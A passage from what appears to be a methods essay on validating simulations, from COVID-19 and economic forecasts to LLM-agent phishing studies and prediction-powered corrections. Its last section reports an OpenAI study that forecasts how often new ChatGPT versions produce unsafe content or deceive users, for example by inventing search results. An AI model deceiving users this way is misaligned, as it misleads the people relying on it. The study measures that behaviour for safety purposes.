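Selecting scenarios afterwards has its own problems. If the models are sound, the scenario closest to reality should give the best projection. Howerton and colleagues found that it did in 57% of comparisons, and they acknowledge that the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Rerunning the models later with the actual vaccine uptake and variants would be a cleaner test, because any remaining error would come from the models.

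### Did COVID-19 forecasting fail?

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2022) argue in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that the forecasts failed because of poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates that react strongly to small changes, groupthink and selective reporting, among other causes. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) contrasts two criticisms of forecasting. Ioannidis considered forecasts necessary but thought that the early ones had been far too pessimistic. Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, objected to basing decisions on any single number when an epidemic can turn out vastly larger than expected.

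Later evaluations partly support the critics. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two-thirds of the models for cases did no better than assuming case numbers would stay the same. But in Cramer and colleagues' evaluation, most models for deaths beat the baseline. Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow cases with a delay, and Cramer and colleagues included only teams that submitted regularly. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* adds that 95% intervals for cases contained fewer than half of the outcomes during the growth phases of three major waves, when hospitals most needed a warning.

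Modellers have replied that critics often mistake scenarios for forecasts. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* responds to Vikram Patel, a public health professor who had complained that estimates of "mountains of dead bodies" caused panic. It points out that such totals were worst cases that assumed no interventions, and that a dire prediction can change behaviour enough to prevent what it describes.

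This is a fair defence of the 510,000 figure, but it doesn't cover the scenarios with strict measures, which resembled what Britain did. Those estimates were too low, whereas Ioannidis had complained of estimates that were too high. The projection for the stricter policy was 8,700 deaths over two years, but Rice and colleagues started their runs from about 15,600 deaths by 9 April 2020. Most of those people had caught the virus before the measures began, so the main fault seems to lie in the estimates of when the epidemic had started and how fast it was growing, not in the idea that the measures would work.

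### What fraud simulations have and what they lack

Epidemiologists can take their contact patterns from surveys. Phishing researchers can use field experiments and organizations' mail logs, which are even better sources. No comparable public data exist for frauds that begin on social media or by phone. Ren and colleagues linked their simulated users at random, and only the platforms could measure how much those links differ from the real pattern.

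Outcome data are a greater obstacle. Cramer and colleagues could score a model on up to 17,006 predictions in a year and a half, while a national fraud survey typically gives one headline rate a year. Complaints arrive more often, but they cover a small and unrepresentative share of victims. Manipulation is even harder to measure, since people may not know they were manipulated and no agency counts the cases. Software is no longer much of a barrier. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared tools for collecting, combining and scoring forecasts. A hub for phishing could probably adapt them, but organizations would need to release click rates every month.

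The mechanism also has to stay stable long enough for a calibrated model to remain useful. The virus changed several times during the pandemic, but each variant still spread through contacts, and modellers could estimate a new R0 from its early growth. Fraudsters, by contrast, deliberately change their methods when the old ones stop working. In an LLM simulation, the simulated victims can also change when the researcher switches to a newer language model.

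A government could hardly leave a random half of the country unprotected during an epidemic, but an employer can withhold a warning from some of its staff, as the company in *Phishing in Organizations* did. This gives fraud researchers a large advantage, because they can simulate the outcomes with and without the warning beforehand, then compare each prediction directly with what happened.

Epidemic models might be a good place to test LLM agents, because conventional models are weakest at representing behaviour. Only 7 of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated explicitly assumed that social distancing or similar behaviour would change. LLM agents could decide whether each household isolates, instead of the model assuming that a fixed 70% do, while ordinary rules handled infection and illness. Researchers could then compare forecasts with and without the agents against the same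 weekly death counts. The test would have to use weeks that weren't used for calibration, because a model with more adjustable parts will usually fit past data better even if its agents don't behave like people.

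## How economics tests its agent-based models

Economists have built agent-based models of markets and whole economies for decades. The agents are households, firms and banks that follow rules of thumb. Most countries publish GDP only once a quarter, so economists see far fewer outcomes than epidemiologists do, and they have argued at length about what a match between model and data proves. Their tests range from weak to strong:

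| Test | What the researcher compares | What a fraud simulation could show |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The agents' behaviour with expert judgement | Fraud investigators find the conversations realistic |
| Known patterns | The output with broad regularities | A few victims suffer most of the losses |
| Chosen statistics | The output with measured numbers | 1.25% of adults defrauded in a year, with a median loss of $200 |
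| Out-of-sample forecasts | Predictions with later data and with rival predictions | A better estimate of next year's rate than this year's rate |

### Familiar patterns

In economics, a stylized fact is a broad regularity that holds across many countries or periods. One example is clustered volatility, the tendency of large price changes in financial markets to follow other large ones. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, count the understanding of this pattern among the main achievements of agent-based models.

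*A Critical Guide to Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics* (Fagiolo, Moneta and Windrum, 2007) describes how researchers compare models with known economic patterns, such as low unemployment when vacancies are plentiful. Researchers first make the agents' rules as realistic as the evidence allows. Then they run the model with many combinations of parameters and keep those that reproduce the pattern. Finally, they study these combinations to learn what causes the pattern.

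Reproducing an observed pattern is a weak test if the pattern is very general, because a model with many adjustable parameters can produce almost any broad pattern. Fagiolo and colleagues give the example of a model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in which firms search for better techniques by trial and error. It reproduces the historical paths of output, capital, labour and wages. Conventional growth models with perfectly rational firms reproduce them too, so we can't tell from the match which account of firms is right.

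### The method of simulated moments

A stricter test uses measured numbers. In the method of simulated moments, the researcher picks some statistics of the real data (the moments) and searches for the parameters that bring the simulated statistics closest to them. The estimate is the parameter set θ that minimizes

(m_sim(θ) − m_data)ᵀ W (m_sim(θ) − m_data)

Here m_data is the list of real statistics, and m_sim(θ) lists the same statistics from a simulation with parameters θ. The matrix W sets how much each gap counts, and the raised T turns the first list of gaps from a column into a row so that the product is a single number. If W has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, this number is a weighted sum of squared gaps. Researchers usually give more weight to statistics they have measured more precisely.

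The phishing field experiment of Lain and colleagues provides two moments. Employees clicked on 5.67% of emails, and 32.1% of employees clicked at least once in eight emails. The first figure comes from many more observations and is nearly six times as precise, so its squared gap gets about 33 times the weight. Take a simple model in which some employees are susceptible and the rest never click:

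| Susceptible employees | Their chance of clicking on each email | Clicks per email | Employees who click at least once | Weighted distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.67% | 5.67% | 37.3% | 27 |
| All | 5.2% | 5.2% | 34.8% | 14 |
| 56% | 10.1% | 5.66% | 32.1% | Almost 0 |

In the second row, for example, the gaps are 0.47 and 2.67 percentage points, and 33 × 0.47² + 2.67² is about 14. If all employees are equally susceptible, no other click probability gives a noticeably smaller total. The method therefore picks the third row.

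A short formula gives the simulated statistics in this example, but a full agent-based model has to be run for every candidate set of parameters, usually many times to average out chance. *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior* (Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues, 2021) surveys this and other ways of estimating such models.

### Different causes with the same fit

The third row fits almost perfectly, but that doesn't mean 44% of the employees are immune to phishing, because a model with no immune employees fits almost as well. In that model, all employees start with the same 4.7% chance of clicking, and a first click raises their chance to 11% for every later email, perhaps because they now expect the emails to be harmless exercises. The model produces 5.6% clicks per email, and 32% of employees click at least once.

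Modellers call this problem equifinality. Different mechanisms can lead to the same result, so a good fit doesn't identify the cause. The cause matters to the employer. If some employees are susceptible and others are not, it makes sense to find and help the susceptible ones. If clicking itself makes people careless, the employer should look at what happens after a first click.

More data can distinguish between the two explanations. If the emails are equally tempting on average, the first model predicts the same click rate for every email, while the second predicts a rise from 4.7% on the first email to 6.5% on the eighth. Ecologists developed this approach, which they call pattern-oriented modelling. They require a model to reproduce several patterns at once, preferably at different scales, such as the behaviour of individuals and the size of the population. Few mechanisms match all the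 patterns, even if each pattern is easy to match alone.

Fagiolo and colleagues recommend testing whether an economic model reproduces several known patterns at once. They cite a labour-market model that jointly reproduces how unemployment relates to vacancies, to output and to wages. They also suggest checking the agents' rules directly against laboratory experiments. For a phishing simulation, the patterns could include the average click rate, the share of repeat clickers and the difference in click rate between easy and hard emails. A model that matches all the patterns could still be wrong, because a mechanism that nobody has thought of might match them too.

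### Forecasting the Austrian economy

In 2007, Fagiolo and colleagues knew of no agent-based model of technological change and business cycles that tried to predict GDP out of sample. *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) reported substantial advances in validation methods. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), Poledna, Miess and colleagues presented what they believe is the first agent-based model to compete with standard models in forecasting the main economic variables.

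The model represents Austria at full scale, with about 8.9 million people and firms in 62 industries. Poledna and colleagues took most of its parameters directly from censuses, national accounts, tax data and tables of what industries buy from one another, which leaves much less room to adjust the model until it fits. Each step lasts a quarter, and each simulation starts from the measured state of the economy in a particular quarter, so the output has a definite date, unlike the fraud rate in MultiAgentFinancialFraudBench, where the length of a step is unknown.

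The researchers started the model in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019, averaged 500 runs per start, and compared the forecasts with what happened up to three years later. They used several rivals. An AR(1) model predicts each variable from its own previous value alone, and a VAR(1) model predicts several variables from one another's previous values. A DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model, the type that many central banks use, assumes that households and firms plan rationally. The table shows how much smaller (+) or larger (−) a model's typical error for GDP was than its rival's:

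| Quarters ahead | Agent-based model against VAR(1) | Agent-based model against AR(1) | DSGE against AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13.0% | +1.7% | +1.1% |
| 2 | +4.3% | −1.8% | −5.7% |
| 4 | +25.6% | −5.5% | −8.2% |
| 8 | +46.0% | −3.4% | −2.0% |
| 12 | +49.2% | −2.7% | +3.7% |

Whether the agent-based model looks accurate depends on which model it is compared with. In forecasts three years ahead, its error was about half that of the VAR(1), but slightly larger than that of the much simpler AR(1). A fraud simulation should likewise have to beat the simplest serious alternative, which is probably last year's survey rate.

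None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The test had little power at long horizons, because a decade contains only about three separate three-year periods, however many starting quarters the researchers use. The result supports the claim that the model can compete with standard ones, but not that it is better. Its practical advantage is that it also gives forecasts for individual industries.

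The test was also easier than real forecasting because Poledna and colleagues used final, revised data. Austria publishes its tables of trade between industries four to five years late, so a forecaster in 2012 would have had to use older tables.

The researchers also tested the model with the actual paths of exports, imports and government spending. Its error in forecasting GDP three years ahead fell by more than half, and was 12% below that of an AR(1) model given the same information, though this difference was again not significant. Much of the original error therefore came from outside influences that the model isn't designed to explain. Fraud researchers could similarly give a simulation the number of phishing emails that staff actually received. Any remaining error in clicks must then come from the simulated people, not from a wrong guess about the criminals' activity.

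Others have since extended the model. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) adds housing markets and other features. Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti calibrate a model of this kind to Italy and evaluate its forecasts for both countries. The 2024 paper cites Pichler and colleagues' forecast of the pandemic's shock to the British economy as an example of recent progress in agent-based forecasting. Such models are well suited to a sudden lockdown, because there are no earlier lockdowns to which a purely statistical model could be fitted. But one success is little evidence of how often the method would succeed.

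### When behaviour changes with the rules

A model can forecast well for years and then fail when circumstances change. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new policy. Fagiolo, Moneta and Windrum discuss this objection, known as the Lucas critique, as a problem for calibrated models in general.

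Suppose callers who know a customer's account number nearly always work for the bank. Trusting them is then sensible, and a researcher would correctly observe that most people do. If criminals steal a million account numbers, that trust causes large losses until people hear about the thefts and start hanging up. Given the new number of criminal calls, a model calibrated before the theft would estimate losses roughly correctly for the first months and overstate them after that.

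Economists try to reduce the problem by modelling how people adjust. In the Austrian model, firms and households keep re-estimating future growth and inflation from recent data. Their other rules of thumb stay the same, so this only partly solves the problem.

LLM agents seem to have an advantage here because they can read a new kind of warning and react to it, which a fixed rule such as "click with probability 5%" cannot do. But they may not react as people would. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, warn that language models can behave erratically in situations far from their training data. The training text also describes people at a particular time. With scams that imitate a relative's voice, an agent might be too trusting because most of the text predates such scams, or too suspicious because it includes many news reports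 about them. If a researcher has tuned the agents to match last year's click rate, that tuning may not suit this year's threats.

### How researchers validate LLM simulations

Most LLM simulations have passed only the weaker tests. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which several LLM agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. Twenty-two of the studies relied mainly on subjective assessments, including 15 that relied on them entirely. In some, the researchers or paid raters judged whether the agents seemed believable. In others, a language model judged the agents, which is circular if the same assumptions about normal behaviour are built into both.

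Other studies checked for well-known social patterns. One found that its network showed the "friendship paradox", in which most people have fewer friends than their friends do on average. But a version of this paradox holds mathematically in any network where people differ in their number of friends, so the simulation was almost certain to pass.

Believable agents can still behave differently from people. In one simulation in the review, early likes attracted more likes, as they do on Reddit, but the effect was stronger among the agents than among real users. Larooij and Törnberg therefore want the test to match the simulation's purpose. A simulation of how a platform's algorithm affects sharing needs its sharing behaviour checked, even if the agents write realistic prose. Similarly, a simulation used to estimate a harm rate needs a check on how often its agents take the harmful step.

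They also found that most studies relied on a single run, which leaves the role of chance unknown.

Wu and colleagues found somewhat better testing in their review of 21 papers, which they chose from leading AI conferences and highly cited work. Fourteen made some comparison with ground truth, though two of these used findings from the literature instead of a dataset. All 14 checked whether the average matched. Nine also checked the spread, and most of those nine found that it was too small. Twenty of the 21 varied at least one element, such as the prompt or the model, to see whether the results changed.

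Nine papers studied questions that depend on differences between agents, such as how opinions polarize, but only four of them checked both the average and the spread. Research on economic games did better because decades of experiments with people provide data for comparison. Fraud simulations are harder to check because nobody has a comparable archive of people's responses to scams.

Only three of the 21 papers made strong quantitative claims about a population, and all three compared their results with human data or observations. A harm rate is this kind of claim. MultiAgentFinancialFraudBench reports fraud rates without comparing them with human data, so only their plausibility supports them as estimates for a human population.

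The email simulation by Miao and colleagues comes closer to the economists' strongest test because the researchers compared it with both real emails and an alternative that used no language model, though they tested email activity rather than harm. Taillandier and colleagues would require such a comparison in explanatory research, where they want LLM agents to explain more than simple rules do. A fraud researcher could compare LLM agents with simple agents that each click at the average rate for their age group. If the LLM agents don't predict clicks better, they make the simulation more expensive but no more accurate.

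### Why LLM agents are hard to calibrate

In a conventional model, a researcher can raise the probability of infection from 3% to 4% without changing anything else. An LLM agent has no such setting for gullibility. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a single trait. The researcher can change the prompt, switch models or train the model further, but any of these changes may affect many behaviours at once. A prompt that makes agents more trusting of emails may also make them more talkative or more willing to share personal details.

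The method of simulated moments also works best when a small change in a parameter causes a small change in the output, because the search can then improve the fit step by step. Prompts lack this property. For example, there is no wording halfway between a paragraph and a bulleted list, and switching from one to the other greatly changed how agents behaved in Ye and colleagues' experiments. According to Larooij and Törnberg, calibration in nearly all the studies they reviewed amounted to adjusting the prompt, generally to make the agents more believable.

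Cost is another obstacle, because searching for parameter values takes many runs. Larooij and Törnberg consider a simulation in which 100 agents each have 10 interactions per step for 100 steps, which requires 100,000 calls to the language model. At June 2025 prices, one run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model. Trying ten values for each of two parameters, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs and costs about $5,000. They put the same search with the larger GPT-4.1 at half a million dollars, but their own figure of $100 per run gives $100,000. Conventional models can run thousands of times for a tiny fraction of these amounts.

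Further training on human data is a more promising form of calibration. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) trained a small language model on politicians' posts on X and users' replies, in English and German. On most measures, the trained agents resembled real users more closely than agents given only a prompt and examples. A score for word overlap with the real replies rose from 0.17 to 0.39 in English but only from 0.10 to 0.15 in German, for which they had far less data. They conclude that researchers should measure realism in the setting where they fitted the agents. By that standard, agents trained on American office workers' responses to phishing would need a new test before anyone used them to simulate German pensioners.

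Researchers can also put adjustable parameters outside the language model. For example, an ordinary rule could set how many emails an agent opens, and the LLM agent would respond only to those. Researchers could then estimate the opening rate from email logs. This makes part of the simulation as easy to calibrate as a conventional model, but leaves the agent's response to each email unchecked. Taillandier and colleagues warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous environment makes simulated behaviour seem credible even though nobody has properly validated it.

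### When the model has already seen the answers

An out-of-sample test assumes that the outcome wasn't used to build the model. The researchers could mostly ensure this for the Austrian model by estimating its parameters only from data up to the starting quarter. But a language model's training text may contain the test data, or news reports and studies about them, which is called data leakage. Researchers may hold back a dataset from their own calibration without knowing that it was in the language model's training text.

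Leakage makes known patterns an especially poor test for LLM agents. A stylized fact is by definition widely known, so the model's training data probably describes it many times. Larooij and Törnberg point out that patterns that seem to emerge from a simulation can be reproductions of earlier studies. This may be the case when simulated users form echo chambers or spread false political news faster than other false news.

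Removing names and dates from the prompt doesn't reliably help. Wu and colleagues note that a language model can often infer which event a disguised scenario describes and use information about the outcome. They argue that many supposed predictions are retrodictions, accounts of events that have already happened, and that success at these doesn't show that a simulation can predict future events.

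Leakage can help a simulation in two ways that are hard to tell apart. A model trained on thousands of accounts of fraud may have learned how victims generally behave, which would carry over to new scams, or it may only have memorised that a particular survey found a rate of 1.25%. One way to distinguish them is to change a detail that should alter people's behaviour, such as the size of the payment a scammer demands, and compare the agents with people who face the new version. Agents that rely on memorised results will tend to give the same answer as before the change.

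Researchers can also test a model against unpublished data or against outcomes from after its training ended. Both tests become less useful over time, because later language models may train on the published results. A phishing experiment that was a fair test of one model may then measure how well its successor has memorized the results.

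## Correcting a simulated rate with a small human sample

A simulation that gets the rate wrong can still be useful if researchers can measure its error. Prediction-powered inference estimates that error from a small sample of people and subtracts it from the simulated rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for fields such as genomics and astronomy, where a machine-learning model can label far more examples than experts can. Its confidence intervals are valid regardless of how accurate the model is.

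Suppose an organization wants to know what share of its staff would click on a certain phishing email. It builds LLM agents for 10,000 employees, and 20% of the agents click. It also picks 500 other employees at random, sends them the email in a phishing field experiment and builds agents for them too. Of these 500, 21% click in the simulation but only 8% in reality. The simulation is 13 points too high, so the corrected rate is

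20% − (21% − 8%) = 7%

The result is 7%, rather than the observed 8%, because agents for the 500 clicked slightly more often than agents for everyone else. If the agents are informative, the people sampled happened to be slightly more susceptible than the staff as a whole, and the simulation contributes only the one-point correction for that difference.

### What the simulation adds

The adjustment is worth making only if agents tend to click when their human counterparts do. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.2 for digital twins. At that correlation, about 19 of the 40 employees who clicked have an agent that also clicked, and about 86 of the employees who did not click have an agent that did.

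With so weak a link, the one-point difference is mostly noise, and it makes sense to apply only part of it. *PPI++*, a later version of the method, therefore includes a weight λ:

corrected rate = real rate of the 500 − λ × (simulated rate of the 500 − simulated rate of the 10,000)

A weight of 1 gives the 7% above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased. The weight affects only the precision. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, give the variance as

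variance = λ² × Var(simulated) / N + Var(real − λ × simulated) / n

where N is the number of people with only a simulated answer (10,000) and n the number with both (500). The standard error is the square root of this variance:

| Estimate | Click rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 20% | 0.4 points | 19.2% to 20.8% |
| 500 people alone | 8% | 1.21 points | 5.6% to 10.4% |
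| Corrected, weight 1 | 7% | 2.02 points | 3.0% to 11.0% |
| Corrected, best weight (0.13) | 7.9% | 1.19 points | 5.5% to 10.2% |

The simulation alone gives the narrowest interval, but its estimate is far from the real rate. The full correction removes the bias but is less precise than using the human sample alone. Agents that matched more of the employees who clicked would not change that here unless they also clicked less often. Even if the agents for all 40 of those employees had clicked, another 65 agents would have clicked when their employees did not, and the standard error of the corrected estimate would be 1.56 points.

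With the best weight, the correction can't do worse than the human sample, at least in large samples. If there are many more simulated people than real ones, it lowers the variance by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. The sample of n people is then worth n / (1 − ρ²) people:

| Correlation | What 500 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 505 |
| 0.2 | 521 |
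| 0.3 | 549 |
| 0.5 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 980 |

So at a correlation of 0.2, thousands of simulated employees add about as much as 21 real ones.

### Gains in practice

Broska and colleagues applied this idea to experiments in 2025 and called it the mixed-subjects design. Researchers plan a single study with both people and simulated participants, and work out how many of each to use for a given budget. When Broska and colleagues tested the design, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas made the human data as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of at most about 13% (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026, *This human study did not involve human subjects*).

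Krsteski and colleagues found smaller gains in most cases. They tested the correction on an American diet survey and two opinion questions, with 100 human answers each and four small language models. Without correction, the estimated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers generated the simulated answers. With the best weight, the error fell to about 3% to 5%. The simulated answers increased the effective size of the human sample by 1% to 7% on average, and by 14% in the best case. With a weight of 1, they reduced it by about a third.

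The best weights in these tests were between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates were mostly the human averages with a slight adjustment. Most of the improvement over the raw simulation therefore came from asking 100 people.

Correcting the total can also leave errors in subgroups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction to everyone in the diet survey, the error fell in six of the seven groups they report but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. An employer who wants a click rate for each department needs a large enough human sample from each one.

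The human data used for the correction also have to be separate from any used to train the model. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between the two, they got the lowest error by using 20% for training and 80% for the correction.

Whether simulated answers are worth paying for depends on how strongly they correlate with human answers. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) give an example with a budget of $5,000, where a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one costs a cent. The budget covers either answers from 1,000 people, or answers from 970 people plus simulated answers for 7,500 others under both conditions of the experiment. The second option is as precise as surveying about 1,900 people without simulation. But van Loon and Kanopka invented the data, with correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. At a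 correlation of 0.2, a simple rate estimated from 970 people and unlimited simulated ones would be as precise as one from 1,010 people, hardly better than spending the whole budget on human answers.

Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human data to estimate the bias would be just as satisfied using those data alone. For a phishing click rate, they probably would, since sending another imitation email costs almost nothing. The correction makes more sense for outcomes that are expensive to measure.

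### How many people a model is worth by itself

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, consider a researcher who has human answers to earlier questions but none to the new one. They simulate answers to the earlier questions and draw a confidence interval around each simulated average. Adding simulated answers narrows the intervals, and eventually too many of them miss the human average. They find the largest number of simulated answers that avoids this, then divide it by a factor that allows for the wider intervals they use. The result is the number of real respondents the model can stand in for.

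On 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, no model was worth more than about 20 pupils. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a model's worth on one task can't be assumed to hold for another.

A sample of 58 people is a poor basis for estimating a harm rate. At a click rate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 10 percentage points in each direction. If a harm affects 1% of people, a sample this size would contain no victims more than half the time.

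### Rare harms

The number of people needed to measure a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

For a 1% rate and a margin of 0.2 points, this is 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002², or about 9,500 people. The table keeps the margin at a fifth of the rate:

| Harm rate | Margin | People needed | With a correlation of 0.2 | Victims expected among 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
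| 10% | 2 points | 860 | 830 | 50 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 9,500 | 9,100 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 96,000 | 92,000 | 0 or 1 |

With 5 victims among 500 people, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%. The correlation between the agents' outcomes and the people's is just as uncertain. If 20% of the agents are harmed, each of the five victims whose agent is also harmed raises the estimated correlation by 0.05. The researcher would have to choose the weight based on those five people. Krsteski and colleagues cite work showing that when the correlation is low, the error added by estimating the weight can cancel the gain.

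If a simulation greatly overstates a rare harm, its outcomes can't correlate strongly with real ones. If 20% of agents are harmed but only 1% of people are, the correlation is at most about 0.2, even when the simulation identifies every real victim, because 19 of every 20 simulated victims weren't harmed in reality.

Chance also limits how much a simulation can improve the estimate. In the earlier population, a tenth of people have a susceptibility of 20% and the rest have none. A perfect simulation would give each person's susceptibility exactly, but it still couldn't predict which of the susceptible people would be harmed on a given occasion. Its predictions would have a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, so adding it to a sample of 500 people would give about the same precision as a sample of 610 people alone.

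Researchers can reduce the human sample they need by using the simulation to decide whom to study. Suppose it flags a tenth of the population as high-risk, and this tenth contains half of all victims. If a quarter of the human sample comes from the flagged group, and the analysis weights each group back to its true share of the population, the required sample falls from 9,500 to about 7,600. Using the same flags only in the correction would reduce it by fewer than 200 people. Hullman and colleagues describe a related estimator, design-based supervised learning, which allows unequal sampling as long as the researcher knows each person's chance of selection.

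### Trust, Correct or Walk Away

Researchers can check whether a simulation is fit for use before trying to correct it. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) proposes a procedure for companies that simulate consumers. The procedure ends in one of three decisions: Trust (use the simulated answers as they are), Correct, or Walk Away.

They distinguish two sources of error. A simulated panel may represent the wrong people, for example too many young city dwellers, or it may give the wrong answers for the right people. Reweighting the panel can fix the mix of people but not their answers. Three diagnostics look for these problems:

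| Diagnostic | What it measures | Good | Walk Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Share of the panel that effectively remains after reweighting it to match real customers | Over 10% | Under 1% |
| Calibration | Slope of real answers against simulated ones in each subgroup | 0.5 to 1.5 | Opposite sign |
| Stability | Agreement between language models on the ranking of subgroups | Correlation over 0.8 | Under 0.5 |

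For slopes that have the right sign but fall outside the range, Tigre and Souto prescribe Walk Away in their main text but allow correction in their summary of the thresholds. They call all the thresholds operational defaults and have not validated them.

The calibration slope is the covariance of real and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated answers. In the phishing example the slope is 0.13, so the simulation would fail. The stability test is weaker because different language models can give similar answers that are wrong about people, as Chen and colleagues found on the forum. So Tigre and Souto use the stability test to rule simulations out, but always require human data before a simulation qualifies for Trust.

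They tried the diagnostics on existing data. Digital twins of 2,058 Americans bought grocery products at given prices 43.1% of the time, compared with 44.1% for the people themselves. Slopes by age, race and income were between 0.80 and 0.93, so the verdict was Trust. But when the target was high-income customers, the slopes fell to between 0.21 and 0.28. The same twins also matched people poorly on the conjunction fallacy, a reasoning error. Their answers correlated with people's at about 0.39, compared with 0.86 for the purchases. A simulation that passes the diagnostics on shopping could therefore still fail on scams, which often exploit errors of reasoning.

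In a second dataset, an older model, Falcon-40B, underestimated Democrats' warmth towards their own party by 18.7 points out of 100 and overestimated Republicans' warmth towards the Democratic Party by 3. Applying the same correction to both groups would make one of these errors worse, and the procedure's recommendation is "Walk Away".

Tigre and Souto propose a correction for people who don't respond. The researcher needs a list of everyone invited, with their characteristics, their simulated answers and whether they responded. A statistical model predicts everyone's answer, and the researcher then adds the errors observed among respondents, giving more weight to respondents who were unlikely to respond. For example, if a quarter of older customers respond, each older respondent counts for four.

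This works only if the recorded information accounts for any link between whether people respond and what they answer. To test this, Tigre and Souto hid some of the human answers in both datasets and tried to recover the true averages. When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded information, the corrected purchase rate was off by at most 0.04 percentage points. When that chance depended on the answer, the corrected rate was off by 1.8 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 4% of the time.

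Fraud research is especially prone to this problem, because a trusting person may be more likely both to join a study and to fall for a scam. Suppose 8% of a population would click on a phishing email. If 30% of those people agree to take part in a study, but only 20% of everyone else does, the click rate among participants is 11.5%. The correction would move the simulated rate towards 11.5%, and adding simulated people would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. A field experiment that sends phishing emails to randomly chosen employees avoids this, because nobody has to volunteer and the researchers record every click.

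### Threats that nobody has met

All these corrections assume that the people sampled represent the target population and face the target threat. If the threat is new, no human answers exist, so the researcher cannot measure the simulation's error.

The error measured on an older threat may not be the right correction for a new one. In the phishing example, the simulation was 13 points too high. Subtracting 13 points from a simulated rate of 30% for a new kind of scam would give 17%, but subtracting them from a simulated rate of 10% would give −3%, which is impossible. Errors can differ greatly even between ordinary emails. If agents clicked equally often on all the emails in Ho and colleagues' hospital experiment, the right corrections would differ by up to 29 points.

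Huang and colleagues' method doesn't need human answers to the new question, but its guarantee holds only if that question is a random draw from the same pool as the earlier ones. This is plausible for next month's fake parcel notice if it resembles earlier ones, but not for the first scam that uses a live video imitation of a relative, which criminals may adopt because people have no experience of it.

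Researchers can sometimes create the missing data by imitating a new threat before criminals use it. An employer can send its staff a new type of phishing email, and the simulated click rate can then be corrected as usual. For scams outside work, researchers generally need volunteers who agree in advance to be deceived at some point. These volunteers may be unusually trusting or unusually interested in security, and agreeing to take part may make them more cautious. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers clicked on generic emails about three times as often as the university staff in Braunschweig. The emails and settings differed, so volunteering may explain only part of this gap, but a simulated rate corrected with the volunteers' data would include the whole gap.

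Because field tests stop before anyone is harmed, they can correct the simulated probability that someone clicks or starts a conversation with a scammer, but not the probability that they send the scammer their savings. For that last step, researchers would need data from real victims, which become available only after the threat has spread.

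## Forecasting misbehaviour before release and checking it afterwards

Researchers can't measure a simulation's error in advance for a threat nobody has met yet, but they can record a forecast and compare it with what happens. None of the fraud simulations described so far has been tested this way, but OpenAI has tested a different kind of simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new version of ChatGPT would misbehave, for example by giving unsafe advice about self-harm, and then measured how often it did.

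### Replaying real conversations

The method has four steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything that came before each message.
2. Delete the current model's reply and let the unreleased model write a new one.
3. Have another language model grade the new replies for known types of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
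4. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attachments, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

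The researchers tracked 20 types of misbehaviour. Eleven concern unsafe content, such as hate or encouragement of delusions, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing search results. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. They made these new forecasts, which are the main ones, after the release but before seeing the outcomes. They applied the method to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

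### How close the forecasts came

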